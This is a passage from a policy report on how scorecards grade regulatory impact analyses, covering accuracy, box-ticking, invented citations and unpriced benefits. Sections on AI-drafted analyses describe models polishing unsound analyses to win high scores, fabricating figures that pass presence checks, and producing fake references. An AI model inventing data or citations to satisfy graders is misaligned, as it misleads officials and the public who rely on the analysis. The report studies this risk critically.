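Neither comparison matches the errors to the RIAs' scores, so neither can show whether high-scoring RIAs contain more accurate forecasts. Someone could now check this using the rules in the Report Card, but would need more than a handful. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, the correlation between score and accuracy would have to reach about 0.55 with 13 rules, or about 0.4 with 25.

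An RIA's score is probably only weakly linked to the accuracy of its forecast. A grader reading an RIA cannot know that a cheaper filter will come on the market or that half the factories will ignore the rule. Graders may also miss a bad assumption that they could have checked, because the Report Card does not assess the underlying science. Ellig describes an RIA for a catfish plant inspection rule, which predicted that the rule would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish. The Department of Agriculture had assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken. An analyst could present that assumption clearly, cite good data on chicken and calculate a range of uncertainty, and the forecast would still be badly wrong.

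### Net benefits

The most direct test would be to check whether rules with better RIAs do more good. Shapiro and Morrall (2012) came closest to this in *The triumph of regulatory politics*. They compared the amount of information in each analysis with the rule's net benefits for 109 economically significant American rules issued between 2000 and 2009, and found little correlation.

Political attention was a better predictor of net benefits. Shapiro and Morrall summarise their results in *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Of the 25 rules that drew fewer comments than the median and did not come out in the last six months of an administration, 17 had above-median net benefits. Of the 44 rules that came out in those months or drew many comments, 30 had below-median net benefits. Shapiro and Morrall, who had both worked at OIRA and supported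 benefit-cost analysis, called the lack of a link between information and net benefits disappointing.

Their study has a serious weakness as a test of scorecards because the net benefits are the agencies' own forecasts. Better analysis can lower these forecasts, as a study of the health effects would for the warehouse rule. It might also raise them by leading an agency to a better option. These effects could cancel out across 109 rules, so the result does not show that analysis is useless, but it does show that a fuller RIA is not a sign of larger net benefits. Shapiro and Morrall also measured how much information an RIA contained, which is closer to a checklist than to the Report Card's judgement of quality.

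The one exception Shapiro and Morrall found was among rules with net benefits between $0 and $100 million, which had less informative analyses than rules with larger net benefits or with net costs. They suspect that agencies felt pressure to report a positive number and cut corners to get one. Another possible explanation is that many of these were smaller rules, and agencies spend less on analyzing those. Harrington and Morgenstern note that the EPA sets its budget for an RIA partly according to the costs or benefits it expects from the rule.

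Scott Farrow, whose work Harrington and Morgenstern also describe, looked at cost-effectiveness instead. He found that rules the government never issued were not much less cost-effective than those it did, and he could not attribute any improvement between proposed and final versions to RIAs. Case studies are more encouraging. From studies of 12 EPA rulemakings and six Canadian ones, Harrington and Morgenstern conclude that good RIAs make the process more disciplined and lead officials to think harder about consequences. Case studies can trace individual decisions, which statistical comparisons cannot do, but 18 cases are too few to show how often RIAs have these effects.

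### Why the evidence is thin

Agencies rarely check how their rules turned out. Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies had no general legal duty to compare predicted with actual costs and little reason to volunteer, since the results could embarrass them. Outside researchers therefore did most of the detailed studies. Few RIAs include plans that would make later evaluation easier. Ellig found a reasonably complete framework for only one of the 108 rules that the Report Card graded on such plans.

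The RIA's contribution to a rule's outcome would be hard to isolate even in a thorough evaluation. A sound rule can fail because the agency lacks inspectors or a new administration stops enforcing it, and a poorly analysed rule can look cheap because an unrelated invention has lowered the cost of compliance.

Agencies also analyse some kinds of rule more carefully than others. Rules with annual effects above $1 billion scored higher in the Report Card, partly because the White House requires a formal analysis of uncertainty for them. If agencies also take more care over rules that they expect opponents to attack, a real benefit of good analysis might not show up in the data. Suppose careful analysis halves the chance that a court overturns a rule, from 40% to 20% for contentious rules and from 20% to 10% for ordinary ones. If agencies carefully analyse only the contentious rules, courts will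 overturn 20% of both kinds, and the quality of the analysis will seem to make no difference.

An RIA may do the most good when it persuades an agency to abandon a bad idea. Carrigan and colleagues had to leave out proposals that agencies never finalised, because courts could not overturn them, so their study does not capture this benefit.

### When a model writes the RIA

The links researchers did find may not hold for RIAs written by AI. When people wrote the RIAs, a high score usually meant that the agency had assigned capable economists to the rule and given them time. Those economists could also have spotted a bad option, corrected a figure or warned the lawyers about a weak argument. The score may have predicted survival in court partly because it reflected this other work. A grader cannot assume that anyone did that work for an AI-written RIA.

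A high score could become a weaker sign of sound analysis if agencies use a model to polish their RIAs. Suppose that half of all RIAs rest on sound analysis, and that graders give high scores to 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The chance that a high-scoring RIA is sound is then 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. Now suppose that agencies use a model to polish the unsound RIAs until 70% of them get high scores. With the same scorecard and graders, the chance falls to 53%.

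The quality of an RIA document was never a perfect guide to the effort behind it. Ellig and Fike warned in 2013 that agencies might add analysis to create an impression of quality, or make an RIA more complex and less informative. The staff time needed for padding used to limit how much an agency could add, but using a model eliminates most of that work.

The court result might partly carry over to AI-drafted RIAs, because judges read the record whoever wrote it. An RIA that covers every category of cost could help an agency's case even if a model drafted it. However, quality appeared to help only where agencies had explained how they used the RIA, and a model would write that explanation on request. The warehouse RIA, which scored 2 for use, falls among the rules where quality made no detectable difference. A fuller explanation could move it into the group where quality appeared to help,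 even though the agency had relied on the RIA no more than before.

Scores would be an even less reliable guide to accuracy and net benefits, which depend on finding the right data and choosing a better option, not on how polished the text is.

AI could also improve the analysis. An agency might have a model compare 50 alternatives where its economists had time for three, or recalculate the benefits under hundreds of assumptions. A high score earned this way could mean as much as one earned by a team of economists, or more. But an RIA can look the same whether a model ran the calculations or only described them, and a grader who doesn't check them may give it the same score either way.

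Researchers could test whether scores predict accuracy as well for AI-written RIAs as for human-written ones without waiting years for the rules to take effect. They could collect both kinds of RIA for the same set of proposals and have graders score them without knowing who wrote which. Separate teams of economists could then estimate the costs and benefits independently. If higher scores went with smaller errors in the human-written RIAs but not in the AI-written ones, agencies would know not to rely on evidence from human-written RIAs when interpreting scores for AI-written ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

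## Criteria met in form but not in substance

An RIA meets most scorecard criteria by containing something, such as a list of alternatives or an estimate of costs. An author can write text that looks like the required item without doing the analysis. A grader would have to repeat part of the analysis to find out whether any work was done, and a grader with many other documents to read will often give credit for what is on the page. This box-ticking does not require dishonesty, because an official with a deadline will put something in an empty template field.

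### How an empty item earns credit

An agency that has already chosen its rule can list alternatives that are certain to be rejected. Suppose the agency behind the warehouse rule asks its model to expand the section on alternatives. The model adds continuous monitoring at every loading bay, which would cost owners far more than the current rule, and an end to all monitoring, which the statute forbids. The agency rejects each in a paragraph of the RIA, and the RIA's score for alternatives might rise from 2 to 3.

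The RIA still omits the option of keeping the current monitoring near homes and relaxing it elsewhere. If that option saved owners $110 million a year and caused $20 million of harm to health, its net benefits would be $90 million, three times the chosen rule's actual net benefits. A grader would have to think of the missing option, which takes some knowledge of where warehouses are and who lives beside them.

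A problem statement is even easier to supply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked what agencies had included in their analyses of economically significant rules issued between July 2011 and June 2013. The agencies stated the purpose of every rule, discussed alternatives for 81% of the rules, and monetised costs for 97% and benefits for 76%. Ellig told the Senate in 2015 that the GAO had apparently accepted "the law requires this rule" as a statement of purpose. A statute can require an agency to act without explaining what is going wrong or why. The GAO warned that the presence of these elements did not indicate their quality. The Report Card's graders looked for evidence about the cause of the problem but seldom found much.

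Monitoring plans are often empty, and a careful reader can tell. "The agency will keep the rule under review and consider changes as appropriate" fills the section, but it names no measure, date or official, so the agency cannot break the promise. In *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK*, Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues (2012) checked whether assessments set operational objectives, which they consider vital for later monitoring. Only 22% of the British assessments did, compared with 53% of the European Commission's.

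A stricter criterion could require a date and a measure, but the author can easily add both, and only what the agency does years later will show whether it intended to follow through.

### Certifications without figures

The largest recent count of items completed without substance covers a short certification that accompanies many American rules. Agencies must analyse how a rule affects small businesses, organisations and local governments, unless the head of the agency certifies that it will not have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". Since 1996, agencies have also had to publish a factual basis for the certification.

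The Office of Advocacy, part of the US Small Business Administration, monitors compliance with this law. For *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens*, its head, Mulligan (2026), collected the Biden administration's final rules from the Federal Register and used AI to classify what each said about small entities. Of about 12,000 rules, 6,265 carried a certification. Mulligan counted a certification as having a basis only if it gave figures or ranges for both the number of small entities the rule would affect and the typical cost to each. He called the others baseless.

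After leaving out high-volume aviation rules, Mulligan found no basis for 2,687 of 3,856 certifications of nonmajor rules, or 70%. For major rules, most of which have an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, the figure was 60 of 204, or 29%. Many of the baseless certifications only repeated the words of the statute.

The conclusion can be right even when the figure is missing. Mulligan accepts that many rules have no meaningful effect on small firms, and his nonmajor total appears to include Coast Guard rules on drawbridges and safety zones, for which one sentence may be enough. Omitting the figure is harder to excuse for major rules, although some of those also have little to do with small firms. In one table, Mulligan leaves out 25 certified major rules from three agencies because they mostly concern matters such as veterans' benefits or government-sponsored mortgage companies.

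The office is also an advocate for small firms. Its report, addressed to President Trump and congressional committees, covers only his predecessor's rules, so it cannot show whether other administrations did better. The GAO had published hundreds of reports on compliance with the same law and reached the opposite conclusion. Mulligan says the GAO's method is misleading.

His count of missing figures is the stronger part of the report, because anyone can check it against the published rules. His estimate that wrongly certified rules would have cost small entities $200 billion to $600 billion is much more open to dispute. The upper end depends on a $400 billion burden from three vehicle emission rules, most of which is business that small firms would supposedly lose because they couldn't get the petrol and diesel vehicles they prefer.

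Mulligan's test for a basis is itself a presence criterion, since it requires two figures, regardless of where they came from. For example, the National Labor Relations Board estimated that its rule on joint employers would cost a small employer $150. Mulligan finds that implausible, but the figure still counts towards a basis. He separately labels certifications "fictional" if they contain false figures or contradict the rest of the rule, and he argues this for each rule individually.

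A grader who marks each section separately would miss some of the contradictions. The Department of Agriculture certified that a change to the food packages in WIC, its nutrition programme for women, infants and children, would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. Elsewhere in the same rule, the department estimated that compliance would take at least 1.67 million hours. Nearly 90% of the affected vendors were small, and the department expected about 150 small vendors to leave the programme. A checklist would have passed both the paperwork and small-business sections because each contained the required estimate or certification.

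### Assessments written to defend a decision

Lack of time explains some empty items, but an agency may also want the document to support a choice it has already made. Ellig testified that American RIAs have often seemed to be "advocacy documents written to justify decisions that were already made". He cited work by Richard Williams on economists in health and safety agencies and by Wendy Wagner, who called one Environmental Protection Agency RIA "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". Ellig also found that administrations of both parties appeared to demand less thorough analysis from the agencies most central to their priorities. Under President Bush, the Department of Homeland Security issued several rules with very incomplete RIAs, and the Obama administration did the same with the first major rules under its health care law. Analysis was probably least likely to change the decisions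 that mattered most to the White House.

Fritsch and colleagues quote a 2002 document in which the European Commission openly said that impact assessment could help "rally support" for its proposals, an approach it later abandoned. They knew of only two cases in which an assessment had led the Commission to drop a proposal, one of them a 2010 plan for a "mountain" label on farm products. The true number may be higher, because officials can abandon an idea before anyone publishes an assessment of it. But many Commission proposals are revisions that existing laws require, which leaves officials less room to consider anything new.

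The prospect of a lawsuit gives agencies another reason to write defensively. A lawyer preparing for court wants a record that covers every topic a judge might raise and contains nothing the other side can quote. Admitting that a rejected option might have worked better would help the official who has to choose, but would be awkward in court. The same is true of two agencies' 2009 admission of a puzzle about fuel-efficient cars.

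Litigation can also improve the analysis. According to Ellig, the Securities and Exchange Commission promised better economic analysis after losing several cases over insufficient work. A grader who sees only the document may struggle to tell whether an agency has learned to analyse better or has only become more skilled at defending itself.

An assessment can serve a purpose even if it persuades nobody. In a 2010 paper, Claudio Radaelli, one of Fritsch's co-authors, described four images of RIA: rationality, power, management and symbols. Seen as a symbol, an assessment shows that the government follows a respectable procedure, whether or not officials use the assessment. A government that wants only the symbol has no reason to pay for more analysis than the procedure visibly requires. Scorecards could even strengthen the symbol, since the government could also display a pass mark.

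### Evidence that assessments are more than a ritual

Fritsch and colleagues set out to discover how perfunctory the exercise really was. They graded 477 British assessments from 2005 to mid-2010 and 251 that the European Commission wrote for binding proposals between 2005 and 2009. They used the same scorecard for both and concluded that impact assessment was "not merely a perfunctory activity" in either system. Most of the economic items became more common over the period:

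| Share of assessments that included the item | UK, 2005 | UK, 2009 | Commission, 2005 | Commission, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some monetised costs | 58% | 82% | 46% | 86% |
| Some monetised benefits | 34% | 60% | 20% | 51% |
| Net benefits or cost-effectiveness | 4% | 61% | 10% | 19% |
| Self-regulation, co-regulation or market-based options | 26% | 28% | 20% | 49% |
| Operational objectives | 20% | 17% | 59% | 60% |

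These are large changes, and officials could not have made all of them by adding a sentence. Putting a monetary value on a benefit requires data and at least a rough calculation. The Commission also more than doubled the share of assessments that considered something other than direct regulation, which is hard to explain if officials were only trying to appear compliant. Several of its scores rose by 20 to 30 percentage points in 2007, when a new internal board began to review the drafts. Fritsch and colleagues caution that the timing doesn't prove that the board caused the rise.

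The British figures are more ambiguous. The share of assessments reporting net benefits or cost-effectiveness rose from 16% in 2007 to 54% in 2008, just after new guidelines introduced two summary pages with space for costs and benefits. Officials may have started doing calculations they should already have been doing, or they may just have filled in the new form. The same pages had space for policy objectives, yet the share of assessments with operational objectives stayed at around a fifth. Officials presumably filled in that space too, but seldom with objectives specific enough to meet the graders' standard.

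The grading rules were also generous. If an assessment explained why it had not examined an effect, the graders entered "Yes", even for a remark as brief as "this policy proposal has obviously no effect on health". Fritsch and colleagues had a good reason for this, since guidelines call for analysis in proportion to the proposal, and a narrow amendment should not lose marks for ignoring the climate. But the rule gives an automatic denial the same mark as a considered judgement. This probably matters most for the social and environmental items and least for the monetised ones.

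The study therefore refutes the strongest version of the box-ticking complaint, that officials do no real work, but it cannot show how good the work was. Fritsch and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether the estimates were any good without later studies of their accuracy.

### When the right-looking text costs nothing

The rise in monetised benefits in Britain and Brussels is reasonable evidence of real analysis, because inventing a convincing estimate would have taken an economist nearly as much effort as making a rough but honest one.

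Language models remove most of that effort. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* says they can produce vast quantities of prose "at the push of a button". A model prompted for the basis of a certification could generate, within seconds, a statement that a rule affects 1,240 small firms at a typical cost of $310 each, with a sentence on how it derived the numbers. The certification would pass Mulligan's test for a basis even if the model had made up both figures.

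When agency staff paste the same boilerplate into hundreds of rules, a simple text search will find every copy. An AI model can write a new paragraph for each rule that mentions the industry, region and type of firm, so repetition no longer reveals an empty item. The problem could get worse if developers train models to satisfy criteria that only check whether an item is present, or if the graders are AI models that accept weak text.

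### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are the best-documented example so far of official text that has the right form but no substance. None of the three documents below was an RIA, so they show that invented references can get through government drafting and approval, but not how often this happens in RIAs.

In May 2025, the White House published the "MAHA Report" on children's health, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had led. The first version had 522 footnotes. At least 21 of the links were dead, and several cited studies did not exist, according to a Washington Post review described in HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026).

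South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in the spring of 2026, and the government published it on April 10. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within about two weeks. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility. The replacement has since been delayed until March 2027, according to Whitehead's *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (2026), which takes its title from the minister's explanation.

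The third case reached a court. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and required every recipient to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. HHS cited seven articles in support, but two appear to be made up, and three others were not in the journals HHS named.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) traces this list to a sworn declaration by a lawyer for the plaintiffs, who looked up each citation. For the three misattributed articles, the plaintiffs found similar papers by the same researchers in other journals, but these did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

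Judge Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) largely barred HHS from applying the new policy while the lawsuit continues. In the accompanying opinion, he described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors, and HHS has not confirmed that anyone used AI. The references were only part of his reasoning. Public Citizen quotes his objection that a pregnancy-prevention programme that never discusses unprotected sex would defy common sense and scientific evidence.

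Crosscheck argues that the bad references appeared where the law demanded evidence and HHS had none. Congress reserved three quarters of the money for copying programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", but HHS admitted in its own notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. Five citations cannot prove a motive, but the pattern is consistent with box-ticking, in which a drafter who must provide evidence and has none writes text that looks like evidence.

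### Whether a scorecard would have caught them

Graders using a standard scorecard would probably have missed the invented references, which might even have raised the score on a checklist. Cecot and Hahn's reviewers counted references to peer-reviewed journals, and an invented article in a real journal adds one to that count. The Report Card gives credit for evidence and documentation, but none of its six criteria covers whether the sources exist. The original 12-criterion version did include a criterion on how easily a reader could verify the data, but even if a grader had discovered the fakes and given a 0 for it, the document would have lost at most 5 of its 60 points. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee could fail an assessment whose rationale rested on false evidence, but only if someone first noticed that the evidence was false.

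A criterion that requires a document to be free of something, as a ban on false references would, takes more work to apply than one that requires it to contain something. A grader can confirm that an RIA monetises some costs by finding one estimate, but has to look up every reference before concluding that none is invented. A grader who checked ten of the MAHA Report's 522 footnotes at random would have had only about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the 21 dead links, and a dead link may just mean that a real page has moved.

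Journalists pursuing a story and a lawyer trying to win a case found the false references. A grader with a fixed list of questions has no such incentive to look for them, and South Africa's Cabinet approved its draft with the fictitious journals still in the reference list.

Invented papers are among the easiest empty items to expose, because a search can show within minutes that a title does not exist. Models connected to a search engine can cite real papers instead, so inventions may become rarer. The HHS paper on adults with multiple partners was real, and finding the problem meant reading it and comparing it with the claim. A grader has no source to look up when a draft includes alternatives chosen to lose to the proposed rule.

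## Effects that are hard to put in money

An RIA can mislead even if its figures are all correct and its sources all exist. The warehouse RIA counts the owners' savings accurately, but it overstates the rule's net benefits fivefold because nobody put a price on the harm to residents. Agencies tend to leave the same kinds of effect unpriced, so these omissions bias decisions in a predictable direction.

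### How an unpriced effect drops out

Some effects of a rule have market prices. A warehouse owner who cuts back on monitoring saves on equipment and technicians, and the agency can calculate the savings from invoices. To price the harm to residents, the agency has to estimate how much emissions will rise, how much of the pollution will reach people, how many of them will fall ill or die, and what avoiding each illness or death is worth. If any of these estimates is missing, the agency has no figure for the harm.

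Impact assessments add up the effects that have a monetary value and describe the others in words. An official who compares options by their net benefits therefore leaves out the effects that are only described. This is quantification bias, in which officials base decisions on the effects that have numbers, however large the other effects are.

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, distinguish two reasons an effect can be hard to price. An agency may not know whether a rule will change what people do, or it may know but have no market price for the result. The Department of Agriculture's 2012 rule on healthier school meals had the first problem. The department put the cost at about $3.2 billion, since food prices are easy to find. It did not price the benefits because some children might throw the healthier food away, and it could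 not estimate the effect on obesity.

Quantification bias usually works against new protections because their costs are easier to price than their benefits. It favours repealing existing protections because agencies can price the savings but often can't price the lost protection.

The EPA's rule on mercury from power plants shows how much can depend on one figure. The EPA estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year and only about $5 million in benefits from lower mercury emissions. It also put a money value on the larger gains from removing fine particles at the same time, but the Supreme Court focused on the mercury figure when it ruled against the EPA in 2015. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits.

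The $5 million covered only lower IQ in children whose mothers had eaten fish caught recreationally in American waters. It left out commercially caught fish, heart disease and harm to wildlife. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) cites a 2005 study by Glenn Rice and James Hammitt that valued the heart benefits of cutting power-plant mercury at $3.3 billion to $4.9 billion a year, about 17 times its estimate for the IQ benefits.

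### How often benefits go unpriced

Masur and Posner collected all 106 major rules that American agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. The agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of two rules and partly quantified both for another 48. For the remaining 56, they gave no figure for costs, benefits or both. Of those 56, 47 had no figure for benefits and 20 had none for costs.

The White House budget office found that 36.7% of the 30 major rules it counted for fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The count excludes rules that mainly move money between groups. Smaller rules get less analysis, and *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (McLaughlin and Mulligan, 2020) calls it a myth that most regulations contain quantitative estimates.

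A partial monetary estimate can still leave out most of what a rule is meant to achieve. Sinden examined 45 EPA analyses of major rules from 2002 to 2015. In 80% of them, the EPA left out benefits that it had described as actually or potentially important, significant or substantial. Fifteen of the rules targeted toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic, but 13 of those analyses put no monetary value on reducing any toxic pollutant. In most of the 13, the only benefits given a monetary value came from reducing fine particles, which the equipment for controlling toxic pollutants also removed.

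Some effects are hard to put in money partly because of what researchers choose to study. Death records are plentiful and deaths are easy to count, so agencies routinely put a money value on deaths. Shrader and Mechanick (2026), in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, point out that asthma attacks, hospital visits and lost workdays are too varied for journals to want a paper on each kind. If a language model drafted an RIA from published research, the draft would have the same gaps, unless the model filled them with invented numbers.

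Not every unpriced benefit is large. In *Regulatory Benefits*, Abdukadirov (2012) used Report Card scores to check how agencies had justified 94 prescriptive rules. For 28 of them, the RIA contained almost no evidence either that a systemic problem existed or that the rule would solve it. Eleven of the 28 had no monetised benefits, although nine of those 11 had a cost figure.

One of the nine was a 2010 health-privacy rule with an estimated cost of $166 million. The Department of Health and Human Services presented no evidence that the abuses it wanted to prevent were happening, and asked the public to comment on the extent of the problem. Masur and Posner suspect that some agencies call a benefit unquantifiable because it would be embarrassing to publish a figure lower than the costs.

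### Whether to price life and nature

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue in their book *Priceless* (2004) that human life, health and nature have no meaningful price. They say a sum of money misdescribes what people lose when a neighbour dies or a species disappears, and that the calculation hides moral choices by appearing objective. Heinzerling has also objected to applying cost-benefit tests to laws about human dignity, because she thinks this disrespects the laws and dignity itself.

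Defenders reply that agencies are pricing small changes in risk, which people already trade for money when they choose a job or buy a bicycle helmet. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. That $1 million is called the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use much higher figures.

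Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, is the best-known defender of the approach. He and others argue that an agency still makes the trade-off when it leaves out the number. An agency that rejects a $100 million rule expected to prevent 20 deaths has treated preventing each death as worth less than $5 million. Sunstein accepts in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies sometimes know only a wide range of outcomes, or cannot assign probabilities to them.

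Even people who want numbers disagree about how to treat benefits that an agency has not priced. Robert Hahn, whose checklists graded earlier RIAs, counted them as zero. He argued that this encourages agencies to supply figures and that any other number would be arbitrary. He entered zeros for rules on double hulls for oil tankers and on toxic pesticides, and Richard Parker replied that the benefits of such rules clearly were not zero. Masur and Posner would have the agency's experts make an explicit guess, use it consistently and revise it as evidence comes in.

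Masur and Posner's answer is the most useful for grading a draft, because critics can correct a stated guess. However, it relies on the "latent knowledge" of agency staff. A language model can produce a guess just as readily without their experience, so a grader would need to know where the number came from.

Both camps could object to the warehouse RIA. Ackerman and Heinzerling could point out that the decision no longer accounts for the residents' health, and Sunstein could point out that the agency has hidden a trade-off between health and money.

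### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a harm can still use break-even analysis to calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. If S is a rule's net benefit before counting the harm, and v is the value of avoiding one unit of it, the rule breaks even at N = S / v units of harm.

For the warehouse rule, S is $150 million a year. If the agency values each death avoided at $13 million, N is 150 / 13, or about 11.5. About 11.5 extra deaths a year from looser monitoring would therefore cancel out the savings. The RIA doesn't include this calculation, although it takes only one line of arithmetic.

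The agency then has to judge whether 11.5 deaths is plausible. If 400,000 people live close enough to breathe the extra pollution, each faces an added annual risk of death of about 1 in 35,000. An air pollution specialist could compare that risk with studies of similar exposure. Counting illness would lower the threshold to ten deaths if asthma attacks and hospital visits cost $20 million a year.

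The actual harm of $120 million is equivalent to about nine deaths, so the rule passes, though not by much. But the agency should also compare it with the better option that the RIA left out, which keeps monitoring near homes and saves owners $110 million. The chosen rule saves only $40 million more than that option, and about three additional deaths a year would cancel the difference. It causes $100 million more harm, equivalent to nearly eight deaths, so it fails this comparison. A rule can pass a break-even test against doing nothing and still be much worse than an available alternative.

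Sunstein suggests ways to make the final judgement less of a guess. If a rule prevents 100 cases of partial paralysis, the agency can set an upper limit on the benefit by valuing each case as if it were a death. It can also work out the cost per unit. A $200 million rule that slightly improves 20 small lakes costs $10 million a lake, which Sunstein thinks is plainly too much. Daniel Farber, another law professor, is less sure, because a lake might be a breeding ground for dragonflies that eat a nearby city's mosquitoes. Sunstein concedes that without reference points such as these limits and unit costs, the result may be little better than a hunch.

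White House guidance recommends break-even analysis, but agencies often skip it. In Sinden's sample, monetised costs exceeded monetised benefits in 15 cases, and the EPA used break-even analysis to account for unmonetised benefits in only three of them. Two of those three concerned fish and other creatures killed by power plants' cooling systems, and the EPA lacked even rough data on many of the species. Heinzerling argues that OIRA has used the method selectively, often to support rules on terrorism and transport safety but rarely environmental ones.

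### False precision at the EPA

In January 2026, the EPA said it would stop monetising the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because the estimates had false precision, meaning they looked more exact than the evidence allowed. It announced the change with a rule on gas-burning turbines. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) had analysed the proposed rule. Its replacement, the EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), compares compliance costs with compliance savings.

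The 2026 document still forecasts that turbines will emit between 15 and 296 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032 than they would have without the rule, but it does not convert those tons into money. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that the 2024 analysis put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. That estimate was for a stricter proposal, so it doesn't apply to the final rule. Without a comparable figure for the final rule, readers cannot tell how much health benefit the EPA gave up by weakening the proposal.

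The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an internal email saying that the change will apply to all proposals from the EPA's air office, not just those on turbines. The EPA disputes how the change has been described, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetising an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the EPA is considering alternative techniques.

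The worry about precision is legitimate and predates this administration. The Mercatus Center's *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis* argues that agencies inflate benefits when they do not disclose how uncertain their risk estimates are. But it recommends publishing upper and lower limits, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the EPA had published ranges for decades. The EPA also questions whether cleaning air that already meets the national standard brings any benefit. Resources for the Future replies that most expert reviews have found no safe threshold for fine particles.

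The EPA tolerated much more uncertainty about costs than about health benefits. It lacked the data to calculate what advanced combustion controls would cost on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. That was reasonable, and the EPA could have treated health benefits the same way, with a rough figure and a warning. Leaving them without a dollar value avoided false precision but implicitly counted them as zero in the total.

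### Budgets that count only costs

The largest saving of 2026 came from the EPA's repeal of its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and of the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for those limits. The American Action Forum's *Endangerment Finding Repeal Officially Lands* (2026) recorded savings of $1.1 trillion. The EPA itself calculated $769 billion in present value, using the method the administration prescribes for its deregulation targets.

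The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, tracks regulatory costs and paperwork. It compared that week's savings with the 1.6 million hours of paperwork that federal agencies added in the same week. Its tally left out climate damage, dirtier air and the extra fuel that less efficient vehicles burn, so it is useful for finding out what firms save but not whether the country gains.

Official targets work similarly. A 2025 executive order requires American agencies to remove ten rules for each one they add and to keep a running total of the costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions among recently completed rules with large economic effects. That is about two to one, although agencies can also count smaller actions and withdrawn guidance towards the target.

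Under such a budget, the warehouse rule would earn a credit of $150 million whether it caused no deaths or 50 a year. The agency must still meet the older duty to weigh costs against benefits, but if it is short of credits, it has a reason to look for savings first and to spend little on finding out how much they harm other people.

Britain may move in the same direction. In October, Kingman and Vadera's *Taming Leviathan* (2026) proposed that the government measure the full cost of regulation to businesses and public services, and hold the total at or below its July 2024 level for the rest of the Parliament. They argue that departments treat regulation as free because its costs fall outside their budgets. This is a problem, and a cap would make departments look for old rules to cut. But a department that couldn't find an offset might have to drop a new rule whose benefits were three times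 its costs. Kingman and Vadera also want stronger independent scrutiny and a review of major measures within five years, which could draw attention back to the benefits.

### Common errors in the case for repeal

RIAs for deregulation often leave out the benefits lost when a rule is repealed. *Flawed Foundations* (Adler, Pals and Welty, 2025), a report for the Institute for Policy Integrity, lists ten requirements that agencies should meet when they repeal rules. The most basic is to count the benefits that the old rule would have provided.

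The baseline can hide those benefits. If the warehouse agency used a baseline in which nobody monitored emissions, relaxing the monitoring rule would appear to do no harm. The baseline has to include the existing rule, even if the agency intends to remove it.

Another error is to count a transfer as a saving. If owners no longer pay the state a $5 million monitoring fee and the state's own costs stay the same, the owners gain what the state loses. Adler and colleagues also warn against reviving outdated data, considering only full repeal, and ignoring an effect because it is uncertain.

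An agency can also reclassify benefits it has already priced. When the first Trump administration proposed repealing a rule on protected wetlands, the EPA cut its earlier estimate of the benefits by 85% to 90%, mostly by moving benefits into the unquantifiable category. The rule's costs then exceeded its monetised benefits. Anyone who read only the new analysis could easily have missed the change. A grader can catch this by comparing the RIA for a repeal with the RIA for the original rule, and a language model could do the comparison quickly.

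### What a scorecard rewards

A checklist that gives a point for monetising "some" benefits gives the same point to an RIA that monetises one minor effect as to one that monetises them all. An author who wants the point will choose the effect whose data are easiest to get. The Report Card has stricter criteria, but the harm missing from the warehouse RIA barely lowered its total score. If graders also give extra credit for a single clear net-benefit figure, they reward authors for leaving out whatever would make the figure less clear.

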